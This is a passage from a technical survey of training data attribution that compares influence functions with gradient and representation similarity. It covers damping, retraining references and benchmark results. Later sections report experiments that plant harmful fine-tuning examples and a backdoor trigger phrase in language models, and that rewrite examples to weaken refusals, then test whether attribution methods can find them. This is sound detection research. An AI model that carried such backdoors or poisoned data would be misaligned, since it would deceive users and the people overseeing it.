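$$(H + \lambda I)^{-1} = \frac{1}{\lambda}\Big(I + \frac{H}{\lambda}\Big)^{-1} = \frac{1}{\lambda}\Big(I - \frac{H}{\lambda} + \frac{H^2}{\lambda^2} - \dots\Big),$$

where the series converges if $\lambda$ exceeds every eigenvalue of $H$ in size. When $\lambda$ is much larger than the largest eigenvalue, only the first term matters, and

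$$\mathcal{I}(z, z_{\text{test}}) \approx -\frac{1}{\lambda}\,\nabla L(z_{\text{test}})\cdot\nabla L(z).$$

*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* explains damping as a penalty on the squared distance from the trained parameters. If the penalty is strong enough, the parameters hardly move when an example's weight changes, and the curvature of the loss has almost no effect on the direction they move. The influence estimate is then approximately gradient similarity times a negative constant, so it ranks the examples from most helpful to most harmful in nearly the same order as gradient similarity.

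A short series with a large scaling factor does the same thing even with no damping. After $J$ terms, the series multiplies a component of the test gradient with curvature $\lambda_j$ by

$$\frac{1 - (1 - \lambda_j/c)^J}{\lambda_j} \approx \frac{J}{c} \quad \text{when } J\lambda_j \ll c.$$

The right-hand side doesn't depend on the curvature. With $c = 1{,}000$ and $J = 100$, directions with curvatures of 1 and 0.1 get weights of 0.095 and 0.0995 instead of the correct 1 and 10. Wang and colleagues estimate that stopping after $J$ terms adds damping of about $c/J$, which is 10 in this example.

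Damping can cancel the Hessian's effect in most directions even when it is much smaller than the largest eigenvalue. Klochkov and Liu used a damping of $\lambda = 5$ for OPT, a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, whose largest Gauss–Newton eigenvalue is about 780. Relative to gradient similarity, a direction with curvature $\lambda_j$ gets a weight of $\lambda/(\lambda_j + \lambda)$, which is 0.006 for the steepest direction. But the average eigenvalue is about $9 \times 10^{-6}$, so the eigenvalues add up to about 12,000, and at most 2,400 of them can exceed 5. The weight is between 0.5 and 1 in the remaining directions, of which there are more than a billion.

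Those few steep directions still affected the scores. Klochkov and Liu compared ten factual sentences and a paraphrase of each, and found that influence generally rated unrelated sentences as less similar than gradient similarity did. They suggest that the steep directions represent sentence structure and common words, which unrelated sentences share. The experiment used only twenty sentences and involved no retraining.

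When the Hessian makes no difference in an experiment, the result is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the damping, the step size and the number of steps. Wang and colleagues note that in published comparisons, influence calculated with LiSSA has sometimes done worse than gradient similarity, and they attribute poor results partly to inaccurate solves. Including curvature made a large difference in Li, Le and colleagues' test on GPT-2 small. The large version of LoGRA scored 0.312 with damping set to a tenth of the average eigenvalue, while gradient similarity on projections of the same size scored 0.058. For Klochkov and Liu's OPT matrix, the same rule would give damping of about $9 \times 10^{-7}$, but they used a value over five million times larger.

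Too little damping can also make the estimates worse, because noise in the estimated curvature has the largest effect in flat directions. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025) reports that as damping increases, the linear datamodeling score often rises to a single peak and then falls. In *Scalable Data Attribution via Forward-Only Test-Time Inference* (2025), which simulates gradient steps to approximate damped influence, accuracy rose steeply over about the first 200 steps and then levelled off.

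### The cost of representation similarity

Representation similarity requires only one stored vector per training example, without a linear solve, damping or training gradients. For GPT-2 small, this vector has 768 numbers and takes up 1.5 KB per passage in half precision. Computing a gradient requires both a forward and a backward pass through the model, and the backward pass typically takes about twice as long as the forward pass.

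The storage gap between influence functions and representation similarity has narrowed. For OLMo-3-7B, an open language model with seven billion parameters, and 2.2 million fine-tuning examples, representation similarity took 17 GiB and answered 1,000 queries in 7 seconds. The smallest version of LoRIF took 81 GiB and 36 seconds. Preparation is now the larger obstacle, since computing and storing the gradients for LoRIF took about 68 hours on one GPU. Nearly all of this work comes before the first answer, so it is easier to justify for thousands of queries than for a few.

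Zhu and Cangelosi describe FastIF, which combines the two approaches by selecting nearest neighbours first and then calculating influence only for them. This avoids most of the dot products, but it misses any influential example that the neighbour search discards. In Barshan and colleagues' logistic regression on MNIST, a filter that kept only the 20 closest images would have discarded almost all of the 20 most influential ones.

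## When does the estimate stop matching retraining?

A better approximation to the inverse Hessian is useful only if the influence formula describes what retraining does. The formula usually comes close for a convex model, but for a neural network its estimate can be far from the result of retraining even when the inverse-Hessian calculation is accurate. This is because training can end at different minima or stop before it reaches one, and two runs on the same data produce different models.

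Basu, Pope and Feizi (2021) concluded that influence functions in deep learning are fragile after comparing influence estimates with retraining. They tested networks trained on datasets ranging from Iris, which has 150 flowers, to ImageNet. The estimates were fairly accurate for shallow networks but often wrong for deeper ones. Accuracy also varied between test examples, and weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the parameters, improved it in some networks.

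Juhan Bae and colleagues replied in 2022 with *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*. They confirmed the mismatch. Predicted and actual changes in test loss had a Spearman correlation of 0.987 for a logistic regression but only 0.039 for a small fully connected network. However, they argued that most of the gap comes from a difference in what the two procedures measure, and less from errors in the calculation. To show this, they turned leave-one-out retraining into an influence estimate in five steps:

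1. Start retraining from the trained parameters instead of the original random ones.
2. Add a penalty for moving away from the trained parameters, which is what damping does.
3. Replace the training loss with one that the trained parameters already minimise, even if training stopped early.
4. Replace the resulting problem with its linear approximation.
5. Solve the linear problem approximately.

Bae and colleagues measured how far each step moved the network's outputs on the training data, averaged over 20 randomly chosen removals. They tested classifiers, regression models, an autoencoder (a network that compresses and reconstructs images) and a small language model. Steps 1 to 3 accounted for most of the gap in every neural network. Steps 4 and 5 usually contributed a tenth as much or less.

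### Several minima

Step 1 matters when a model can fit its training data in more than one way. Take a least-squares model $x^\top\theta$ with two parameters and two training examples: input (1, 0) with target 1, and input (1, 1) with target 3. The only perfect fit is $\theta = (1, 2)$. Without the second example, any $\theta$ whose first coordinate is 1 fits perfectly.

After the example is removed, gradient descent from (0, 0), a cold start, stops at (1, 0) because the remaining example never changes the second coordinate. A warm start from the trained parameters (1, 2) leaves them unchanged because they already fit the remaining example. For a test input of (0, 1), removing the example therefore changes the prediction from 2 to 0 with a cold start but leaves it at 2 with a warm start. Influence functions also predict no change, because the trained model fits the removed example exactly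 and the gradient of the loss on that example is zero.

Influence describes small movements around the trained parameters, so a warm start is the fairer comparison, but the estimates can still disagree with retraining. Among five networks that Bae and colleagues trained on a tenth of MNIST, a warm start raised the Spearman correlation between influence and retraining in four, to at most 0.58. In the fifth, the correlation fell from −0.07 to −0.51. With only 20 removals, correlations of 0.4 can easily arise by chance, so the individual values are unreliable. Bae and colleagues also chose the removals at random, whereas Koh and Liang tested the images with the largest influence scores. Most random examples probably have small effects, which are hard to distinguish from the noise of retraining.

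Bae and colleagues found that stronger weight decay, which makes the training problem behave more like a convex one, reduced all five parts of the gap. This matches the fragility study, but the two studies' findings on depth differ. Bae and colleagues found no strong relationship between a network's depth and any part of the gap, although they tested this only on fully connected networks. They also criticise the fragility study for getting its reference answers from networks trained with strong weight decay or to convergence, since people rarely train that way.

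### Early stopping and damping

If training stops early, a warm start also continues the unfinished training. Bae and colleagues consider this extra training a nuisance and argue that an estimate that ignores it may be more useful than retraining. The resulting gap was the largest of the five for their language model, which they trained for only 10 epochs (passes through the data) because it soon began to overfit. For a fully connected network, the gap shrank with longer training.

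These measurements can overstate the effect on a ranking, because early stopping changes the order of the examples only when the extra movement differs from one removal to another.

Damping keeps the new parameters close to the old ones, whereas retraining doesn't restrict how far they move. More damping makes the linear approximation and the solve more accurate, but makes the estimate less like the result of retraining. The effect of different damping can also be mistaken for a difference between algorithms. Koh and Liang reported that the stochastic series gave better results than conjugate gradients, but Bae and colleagues traced this to Koh and Liang's software, which used different damping for the two methods.

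### The proximal Bregman response function

Steps 1 to 3 together define what Bae and colleagues call the proximal Bregman response function. Write $\theta_s$ for the parameters where training stopped and $f(x,\theta)$ for the model's output. When the extra weight on $z$ is $\epsilon$, the function gives the parameters

$$\theta(\epsilon) = \arg\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n D_i\big(f(x_i,\theta), f(x_i,\theta_s)\big) + \epsilon L(z,\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta_s\rVert^2,$$

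with $\epsilon = -1/n$ for removal. The Bregman divergence $D_i$ measures how far a new output $a$ has moved from the old output $b$. If $\ell(a, y_i)$ is the loss for output $a$, then

$$D_i(a,b) = \ell(a,y_i) - \ell(b,y_i) - \nabla\ell(b,y_i)^\top(a-b).$$

For squared error, the label cancels and this equals $(a-b)^2$. The sum is therefore smallest when the model repeats its old predictions, including the wrong ones. The term $\epsilon L(z,\theta)$ pushes the model to fit $z$ less well, and the last term is the damping penalty.

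The influence function estimates how the trained model would change if we made it fit one example less well while keeping its parameters and its predictions on the training data close to what they were. Leave-one-out retraining instead produces the model we would have got by training without that example from the start.

The connection to influence comes from differentiating this objective. At $\epsilon = 0$ the minimum is $\theta_s$, however early training stopped, because neither the divergence nor the penalty can fall below zero. The divergence is also flat at $a = b$, so its second derivative with respect to the parameters is the Gauss–Newton matrix $G$. The derivation from the zero-gradient condition then gives

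$$\left.\frac{d\theta(\epsilon)}{d\epsilon}\right|_{\epsilon=0} = -(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\nabla L(z,\theta_s).$$

This is the damped influence formula. It requires only a loss that is convex in the model's outputs, such as squared error or the usual classification loss, even if the loss isn't convex in the parameters or training hasn't finished.

The earlier one-parameter problem, which fits $\theta$ to 1, 2, 3 and 10, shows how the estimate can differ from retraining. Suppose training stops at $\theta = 3$ instead of reaching the mean, 4. The table gives the change in $\theta$ from 3 after removing each number, with no damping.

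| Number removed | Retraining to the new mean | Proximal Bregman response | Influence estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.00 | +0.67 | +0.50 |
| 2 | +1.67 | +0.33 | +0.25 |
| 3 | +1.33 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | −1.00 | −2.33 | −1.75 |

Retraining differs from the proximal Bregman response by 1.33 in every row, so both rank the numbers in the same order. The stopped model fits the 3 exactly, so the response for the 3 is zero. Its retraining effect is 1.33, most of which is the rise from 3 to 4 that would have happened anyway. The influence estimates are three quarters of the responses because each number has a leverage of 1/4.

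For the five MNIST networks, influence agreed with the proximal Bregman response much better than with either kind of retraining. These are Spearman correlations for the change in test loss:

| Network | Cold start | Warm start | Proximal Bregman response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
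| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

The agreement is partly built in, since Bae and colleagues constructed the function from the same approximations that influence functions make. The last column tests the accuracy of the linear approximation and the solve, which is reasonably good in most of these networks. Whether the function is a good substitute for retraining depends on the task. Bae and colleagues argue that finding mislabelled examples doesn't require knowing the exact effect of leaving them out. But someone choosing data for a new model needs to know what training without an example would do, and the high correlations in the last column don't show that.

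### Further training as a reference

*Final-Model-Only Data Attribution* (2024) addresses the case where only the finished model is available. Someone in that position can't find out how training would have gone without an example, but can measure how sensitive the model is to that example now. The paper's proposed reference is to train the model further with and without the example, subtract the change that further training causes anyway, and average over random seeds.

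Gradient similarity and influence both approximate this reference. In the paper's experiments, methods based on gradients alone were sometimes very accurate after a little further training, but became less accurate as training continued. Influence methods were more stable, but their accuracy was surprisingly low. The best method after one step of further training can therefore differ from the best method after a thousand.

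In controlled experiments, Li, Zhao and colleagues measured how much this choice matters when the calculations are nearly exact. In their FashionMNIST logistic regression, the ranking from one gradient step was almost unrelated to the inverse-Hessian ranking (tau = 0.043). Five steps gave nearly the same ranking as one (tau = 0.957), so five steps were still far from a refit. Multiplying the extra weight used in up-weighting by 10,000 lowered the agreement between up-weighting and removal from 0.980 to 0.771.

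Li, Zhao and colleagues repeated the comparison on a small convolutional network trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images for 50 epochs. Up-weighting and removal now gave unrelated rankings, with a tau of −0.052 for an extra weight of 0.001 and 0.060 for an extra weight of 0.1. They call the removal "local LOO" without defining it, but it apparently means optimising further from the trained network without the example. If so, the result doesn't show whether up-weighting agrees with retraining from scratch.

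The two sets of effects agreed on whether an example was helpful or harmful only 5% of the time for the smaller weight and 11% for the larger. Unrelated effects, evenly split between positive and negative, would agree about half the time. So adding weight to an example and removing it nearly always moved the test loss in the same direction. A likely explanation is that the network hadn't finished training, and further optimisation moved the loss the same way whichever example we changed. Irregularities in that optimisation could also hide the small differences between examples. The experiment shows that local removal can be an unreliable reference for a neural network, but it doesn't directly measure the error of the influence formula.

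### Randomness between training runs

Retraining once without an example is a poor measure of its effect when random differences between training runs can hide that effect. Suppose removing an example raises the test loss by 0.001 on average, while the loss varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.01. If the runs are independent, we need 200 runs with the example and 200 without it just to make the standard error of the difference in mean loss as small as the effect.

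In *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025), Mlodozeniec and colleagues therefore define the effect of an example as a change in the distribution of trained models. An example can change the spread of the models' outputs as well as their mean. Suppose the loss on a test example is 0.1 in nine runs out of ten and 2.0 in the tenth, and that removing a confusing training example makes it 0.1 every time. The mean loss falls from 0.29 to 0.1, but nine out of ten comparisons between runs with the same seed could show no change.

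The paper also shows, without the usual convexity assumption, that influence functions follow from this definition as a limit of differentiating through training. This offers another explanation of why influence functions can be useful for neural networks. They may predict an average over training runs even when they fail to predict the difference between two runs.

Li, Le and colleagues, who developed the compressed-gradient method LoRIF, followed this approach in a leave-one-out test on GPT-2 small. They used 1,024 training passages and chose 50 of them at random before calculating any scores. For each of 50 seeds, they trained one model on all the passages and 50 models, each missing a different one of the chosen passages, for 2,550 runs in total. To keep the runs as similar as possible, those with the same seed shared their starting parameters and data order, and deleting a passage changed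 only its own batch, which shrank from eight passages to seven.

They averaged both the changes in loss and the influence scores over the 50 seeds. For each of 487 test passages, they compared the ranking of the removed passages by average change in loss with the ranking by average influence score. The mean Spearman correlation was 0.397 (95% interval 0.385 to 0.408) for LoRIF and 0.365 (0.353 to 0.377) for LoGRA, the projection method LoRIF builds on. These intervals reflect only the choice of test passages.

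This agreement is much better than Bae and colleagues found for retraining from scratch, even though the removals were again random. Averaging may be the reason, but the model, the data and the pairing of runs also differed, and the training set was small enough for each passage to have a fairly large effect. Li, Le and colleagues did not test representation similarity here, so the result shows only that influence is informative about single removals.

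### Methods that follow the training run

Instead of changing the reference, we can change the estimate so that it accounts for how training actually went. Let $s_t$ be the rate at which the parameters after $t$ gradient steps change with the extra weight on $z$. With a step size of $\eta$, differentiating one step of gradient descent gives

$$s_{t+1} = (I - \eta H_t)\,s_t - \eta\,\nabla L(z,\theta_t),$$

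where $H_t$ is the Hessian at step $t$. The last term is the direct effect of the example at that step. The matrix in front carries earlier effects forward, reducing them in directions where the loss curves upwards.

If the Hessian and the gradient stayed constant for $T$ steps, the response would have the same form as the stochastic series for the inverse Hessian, stopped after $T$ terms. It approaches the response in the influence formula as $T$ grows, but after a short run it still falls short in flat directions, so early stopping limits the response in much the same way as damping. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $T = 100$, the response to a gradient of 1 is 1.00 for a curvature of 1, which is the full response. For a curvature of 0.01 it is 9.5, compared with 100 at convergence.

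SOURCE, which Bae and three colleagues introduced in 2024, makes this calculation practical for larger networks. It divides the training run into a few segments and treats the Hessian and the gradients, both estimated from saved checkpoints, as constant within each. It then calculates the response within each segment and carries the effects through later segments. This lets it handle training that stopped early or had several stages with different data. In their experiments, it predicted the results of retraining better than existing methods, especially in those two situations. It requires checkpoints from the original run, which people who download a finished model rarely have.

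MAGIC, by Andrew Ilyas and Logan Engstrom (2025), drops the assumption of constant segments. It fixes the starting parameters and the data order, then calculates the exact derivative of the final test loss with respect to the weight of every training example by working backwards through the whole training run. In their tests, its predictions almost perfectly matched the results of retraining with the same seed when they removed a small part of the data. The calculation takes several times as much computation as training and has to be repeated for each test loss.

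MAGIC predicts what would happen in one particular training run, which is useful for investigating an existing model. The distributional approach of Mlodozeniec and colleagues estimates what would happen across possible random runs, which is more relevant to choosing data for a model not yet trained. A training example could matter by one measure but not the other. MAGIC is still a linear extrapolation, and its accuracy falls as a larger share of the data is removed.

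### Removing many examples

Removing a group of examples is a larger change than removing one, and the examples can interact, as the duplicates in least squares did. When Bae and colleagues removed a larger share of the data from a network trained on MNIST, the error of the linear approximation rose sharply. The gap between cold and warm starts also grew, because the shape of the training loss changes more when more data is missing.

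The estimate can still get the direction of a group's effect right. Li, Le and colleagues ranked all 232,585 training passages for each of ten test passages, removed groups from either end of the ranking and retrained GPT-2 small with three seeds. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token (a word or piece of a word). Lower perplexity means better prediction.

| Passages removed | Perplexity change, most helpful removed | Perplexity change, most harmful removed |
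|---|---|---|
| 128 | +0.87 | −0.07 |
| 1% | +2.87 | −0.68 |
| 10% | +7.87 | −2.65 |
| 25% | +13.11 | −4.25 |

Fewer passages also meant fewer training steps, which may explain part of the rise in the middle column. This is much less likely to explain the falls in the last column, where the models improved on the test passages despite less training. The sizes of these changes are uncertain because there were only ten test passages and no control with random removals. LoGRA gave similar results, and the difference between the methods was too small to measure reliably for groups of 128.

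### Rewriting examples instead of reweighting them

In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) found much weaker group effects when the target was a broader behaviour. They studied abstention, in which a language model declines to answer a question that has no reliable answer. They used EK-FAC to estimate how each fine-tuning example affected the probability of suitable responses to 300 such questions, and selected the most helpful 2.5% of the examples and the most harmful 2.5%. They then repeated the fine-tuning of four models, with one to seven billion parameters, after deleting each group or doubling its weight.

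Neither change worked reliably. Sometimes the models abstained more often when the influence scores predicted they would abstain less, or less often when the scores predicted more. Varying the weight produced no consistent pattern. Luo and colleagues kept the order of the training data fixed, so reshuffling can't explain these results.

They then kept the selected instructions but rewrote the responses to say that the model could not answer. This raised abstention recall (the share of unanswerable questions that the model declined to answer), usually by much more than rewriting random examples did.

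| Model | No change | Random rewritten | Helpful rewritten | Harmful rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 0.354 | 0.385 | 0.430 | 0.490 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.475 | 0.476 | 0.561 | 0.632 |
| Gemma3-4B | 0.420 | 0.475 | 0.628 | 0.493 |
| OLMo2-7B | 0.469 | 0.502 | 0.597 | 0.633 |

Responses that encouraged answering had the opposite effect. The models in the last two columns also declined more questions they should have answered, but on average F1, which combines precision and recall, still improved on random rewriting.

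The same contrast appeared when Luo and colleagues applied the method to safety refusals in OLMo2-7B. The original model scored 0.841 on HarmBench, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests. Doubling the weight of examples predicted to help lowered the score to 0.816, and doubling the weight of those predicted to harm raised it to 0.863, the reverse of the prediction. Rewriting the examples predicted to help so that they encouraged compliance lowered the HarmBench score to 0.416, compared with 0.631 for random examples. Rewriting them to encourage refusal raised it only to 0.859, and the score on XSTest, which includes harmless requests that sound dangerous, fell from 0.516 to 0.252.

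Influence predicts the effect of changing how much an example's gradient counts, as up-weighting and deletion do. Rewriting the example replaces that gradient with a different one. The success of rewriting is therefore evidence that influence finds examples worth editing, but it doesn't validate the predicted effects of the original examples. The influence scores also used the probability of particular responses, while the test measured whether models abstained. This difference may partly explain why deletion and up-weighting failed, since the perplexity test on GPT-2 measured the same loss that the scores were meant to predict.

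Luo and colleagues compared influence with other ways of selecting examples on OLMo2-1B, rewriting the same number each time, to find out whether influence was needed. The alternatives included TRAK, gradient similarity, gradient length, training loss, random choice and a linear probe, which is a simple classifier trained on the model's internal vectors to recognise unanswerable questions. Influence produced the largest lasting changes, whether or not they ignored its sign. The probe worked better than influence early in training when the new responses discouraged abstention, but it later lost this advantage. It did much worse than influence when the new responses encouraged abstention, possibly because many of the examples it selected already contained refusals. The comparison covers one small model and doesn't include a nearest-neighbour search.

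## Does influence beat similarity on neural networks?

Several studies compare influence with nearest-neighbour search on neural networks, and their results conflict, partly because they use different tests. Some remove the top-ranked training examples and retrain the model. Others plant errors in the training data and check whether a method finds them, or check that its rankings meet a basic requirement, such as depending on the model at all. Of these tests, only removing examples and retraining measures the effect that influence is supposed to estimate.

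### Removal and retraining

Influence has its widest lead in Li, Le and colleagues' linear datamodeling scores for GPT-2 small, where EK-FAC scored 0.394 and representation similarity 0.010. But similarity can score near zero even when the nearest neighbours are the examples that affect the prediction. Suppose only three of 10,000 training examples affect a prediction, all equally, and similarity ranks them first, with cosines of 0.8. The other cosines vary around 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.1. Over random halves of the data, the sum of the irrelevant cosines has a standard deviation of about 5, while the three important examples contribute a standard deviation of only about 0.4. The correlation between the summed cosines and the prediction is then about 0.09.

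Pezeshkpour, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP*, tested the highest-ranked training examples directly by retraining without them. They fine-tuned the language model BERT on two classification tasks. The task in SST is to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and it has 6,920 training sentences. The task in MNLI is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and they used 10,000 of its training pairs. For each of 50 random test examples, and separately for each method, they removed the 50 or 500 highest-ranked training examples, retrained, and measured the change in the probability of the class the original model had predicted.

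| Method | SST, 50 removed | SST, 500 removed | MNLI, 50 removed | MNLI, 500 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | −0.028 | −0.021 | −0.039 | −0.029 |
| Representations, Euclidean | −0.028 | −0.540 | −0.102 | −0.266 |
| Representations, cosine | −0.072 | −0.430 | −0.088 | −0.306 |
| Influence | −0.054 | −0.526 | −0.042 | −0.407 |
| Gradients, dot product | −0.058 | −0.516 | −0.022 | −0.446 |
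| Gradients, cosine | −0.082 | −0.528 | −0.030 | −0.279 |

When Pezeshkpour and colleagues removed 500 examples, influence and Euclidean distance did equally well on SST, and influence did better on MNLI. When they removed 50, distance did better on MNLI, and influence was hardly better there than random choice. They give a standard deviation only for random removal, about 0.02, so the smaller differences may be noise.

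The similar results on SST are surprising because the rankings by similarity and by influence were only modestly correlated. The size of the removed groups may partly explain this. On SST, 500 examples are 7% of the training set, and most of the examples either method chose probably had the predicted label. Removing that many examples of one class could lower its predicted probability even if the method had chosen badly within the class. Removing 500 random examples with the predicted label would have been a useful control.

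Another likely reason is that this test calculated influence only for the last layer. That layer's gradient is computed from the same internal vector that representation similarity compares, and neither method accounted for how that vector would change when BERT was fine-tuned again. Calculating influence for the top five layers took about five minutes per test example, compared with less than 0.01 seconds for the last layer alone.

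Training examples with very high loss also reduced the advantage of influence. Pezeshkpour and colleagues found that these examples dominated the influence rankings for many test examples, while similarity gave more varied lists. If the 50 top-ranked examples are mostly such outliers, removing them may have little effect on a particular prediction, which could explain the weak result for influence on MNLI with 50 removed.

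Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, trained on the selected examples instead of removing them. For each validation example, they took the top-ranked training example, then fine-tuned a model on all the chosen examples. They fine-tuned two language models with seven billion parameters each, Llama 2 and Mistral, using LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. The three tasks were naming the emotion in a sentence, transforming sentences and solving arithmetic problems.

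On the first two tasks, models trained on examples chosen by similarity were more accurate than models trained on examples chosen by influence. On arithmetic, all the methods did about as well as training on the full set. But this experiment measures how well the chosen examples teach the task rather than how much the original model depended on them. A method that repeatedly picks the same few outliers will produce a poor training set even if each outlier has a large effect.

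### Planted errors and harmful examples

Planting examples in the training data gives a known set of targets without any retraining. Li and colleagues mixed 20 harmful requests and answers with ordinary instructions. As a group, the harmful examples clearly had an effect. After fine-tuning on the mixture, attacks on Llama 2 succeeded 90.48% of the time, compared with 0.48% after fine-tuning on ordinary instructions alone. They then checked how often each method ranked a harmful training example first for a new harmful request. These are the results when harmful examples made up 8% of the data:

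| Method | Llama 2 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | 0.1% | 21.2% |
| Influence, LiSSA | 0.3% | 21.2% |
| Influence, DataInf | 7.3% | 10.0% |
| Representation similarity | 97.7% | 96.0% |

DataInf is a faster approximation to influence designed for LoRA. On Llama 2, LiSSA did much worse than choosing at random, which would succeed 8% of the time, so it must have ranked ordinary examples first for nearly every harmful request. Similarity did less well further down its rankings. On Mistral, only 16.1% of its top 20 examples were harmful, compared with 10.8% for LiSSA.

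Similarity also did better at finding training examples with the same trigger phrase or from the same task category as the test example. On Llama 2, the training example that LiSSA ranked first had the right trigger 72% of the time when the data contained one trigger phrase, and 37% of the time when it contained three. Similarity got 100% in both cases. Li and colleagues assumed that the most influential example shares the test example's trigger or category, and didn't check this by removing single examples. If 100 training examples teach the same operation, removing the one most like the test example may change almost nothing.

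One of the three explanations Li and colleagues give for the failures of influence is that the Hessian has low rank under LoRA, so damping makes its inverse close to a multiple of the identity matrix. Their results suggest that the Hessian had little effect, since LiSSA's accuracy was within one percentage point of gradient similarity's in 16 of 18 tests. However, low rank alone doesn't cause this. If we use the Gauss–Newton matrix, training gradients have no component in the directions with zero curvature, so those directions don't affect the scores. The Hessian has little effect only if the damping is also large compared with the curvature in the other directions. The comparison is therefore better evidence about gradient similarity than about influence with lower damping.

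They also point to uncertain convergence. As fine-tuning progressed, the accuracy of the gradient methods stayed low and unstable, while similarity remained accurate.

They consider the most fundamental explanation to be that a change in parameters need not reflect a change in behaviour. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on harmful examples and on ordinary ones moved the parameters by the same distance, 0.13, but the success rate of attacks rose by 90.71 percentage points with the harmful examples and 0.24 with the ordinary ones. This is a weak argument against using influence functions to estimate changes in test loss, because those changes depend on the direction of the parameter change as well as its length.

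An experiment with wrong labels gave the opposite result. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the previous study, gave wrong labels to 20% of 45,000 CIFAR-10 training images. They then ranked the images by how much each appeared to harm predictions on 5,000 correctly labelled images.

Each ranking's score is its average precision. To calculate it, we go down the ranking and, at each planted error, note what share of the examples so far are planted errors. We then average these shares. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one about 0.2 here. The table gives the results for four image networks.

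| Method | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.198 | 0.198 | 0.198 | 0.198 |
| Representation similarity | 0.216 | 0.198 | 0.369 | 0.216 |
| Gradient similarity, trusted loss | 0.401 | 0.306 | 0.308 | 0.236 |
| LiSSA, trusted loss | 0.535 | 0.409 | 0.307 | 0.237 |
| TracIn, trusted loss | 0.349 | 0.501 | 0.441 | 0.350 |
| TracIn, correct-class output | 0.602 | 0.746 | 0.801 | 0.647 |

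TracIn sums gradient dot products over several training checkpoints. "Trusted loss" means the method estimates effects on the loss for the trusted images. The last row instead uses the network's output for the correct class, before the outputs become probabilities.

On ResNet-18, similarity was barely better than chance and LiSSA was far better. On VGG-19, similarity beat both LiSSA and gradient similarity, although its score varied a lot (a standard deviation of 0.100 over three training runs). The similarity baseline compared each image's vector with the average vector of the trusted images in a class. A more natural way to find wrong labels using similarity would be to check whether an image's label disagrees with those of its nearest neighbours, which this baseline didn't do.

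Li and colleagues also removed the top-ranked 10% of the images and retrained ResNet-18. Test accuracy rose by 1.4 percentage points with LiSSA and 3.2 with TracIn, using the correct-class output, but fell by 2.7 with similarity and 1.7 with random choice. The comparison with the original network isn't very reliable, because removing a random 1% of the images lowered accuracy by 2.6 points, more than removing a random 10% did. But LiSSA's advantage of about four points over similarity is large compared with the variation between runs.

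### When similarity finds a backdoor

Li and colleagues then planted a backdoor, a phrase that makes a model misbehave, in the fine-tuning data of three language models. The data consisted of 5,000 science questions. In 500 of them, a trigger phrase appeared in one kind of context together with a wrong answer. Another 500 had the trigger in a different context and kept the right answer. A good method should find the first group and ignore the second. These are the average precisions:

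| Method | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.105 | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| Representation similarity | 0.492 | 0.258 | 0.626 |
| Gradient similarity, answer output | 0.221 | 0.260 | 0.448 |
| TRAK, answer output | 0.193 | 0.196 | 0.450 |
| TracIn, response loss | 0.481 | 0.246 | 0.115 |
| TracIn, answer output | 0.872 | 0.855 | 0.464 |

Similarity had the best score on Llama and beat most of the gradient methods on Qwen, probably because of the trigger phrase. The poisoned training examples contain the trigger and most of the clean ones don't, so a test question with the trigger is likely to have an internal vector close to those of the poisoned examples. When Li and colleagues used test questions without the trigger on Qwen, similarity's average precision fell to 0.075.

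Similarity also ranked many harmless examples highly. On Qwen, 21% of its top 500 examples had the trigger with a correct answer, about twice the share in a random selection. On every model, its scores varied widely between the three training runs.

Removing the top 500 examples by similarity and retraining Qwen lowered the success rate of the attack from 80.9% to an average of 56.8%, with a standard deviation of 41 points. Removing the top 500 by TracIn, using the answer output, lowered it to 5.3%, almost as low as the 5.0% that Li and colleagues got by removing exactly the poisoned examples. After removal by TRAK, using the same output, the rate was still 81.1%. None of the language model tests used LiSSA or EK-FAC, so they don't show how well a more direct calculation of influence would have worked.

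TracIn may have an advantage because it uses earlier checkpoints. Once a model has learned a poisoned example, its error on that example is small, and so is the gradient. But TracIn leaves out how later training steps reduce an example's earlier effect. Bae, Lin and colleagues account for this reduction with SOURCE, the method in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolling*.

The choice of test quantity also made a large difference. With TracIn on Qwen, changing from the average loss over the whole response to the output for the answer raised average precision from 0.481 to 0.872. A single wrong answer letter contributes little to the average loss of a long response: in a response of 40 tokens, it has a weight of 1/40.

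### Sanity checks

Some studies ask only whether a ranking looks reasonable. Hanawa and colleagues proposed three minimum requirements for explaining predictions with similar examples:

- The ranking should change if a randomly initialised network replaces the trained one.
- The top-ranked training example should belong to the class that the model predicted.
- If the classes contain hidden subclasses, the top-ranked example should come from the same subclass as the test example.

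To test the third requirement, they randomly merged each dataset's original classes into two, trained a model on the merged classes, and checked whether the top-ranked training example came from the same original class as the test example. They used six image, text and tabular datasets, with logistic regression and neural networks. The table gives the average share of test examples that met the last two requirements.

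| Measure | Same class | Same subclass |
|---|---|---|
| Raw inputs, Euclidean | 0.615 | 0.644 |
| Last hidden layer, Euclidean | 0.880 | 0.631 |
| Last hidden layer, cosine | 0.888 | 0.636 |
| Last hidden layer, dot product | 0.579 | 0.284 |
| Influence | 0.372 | 0.309 |
| Influence as a cosine | 0.779 | 0.659 |
| Gradients, dot product | 0.701 | 0.403 |
| Gradients, cosine | 0.996 | 0.753 |

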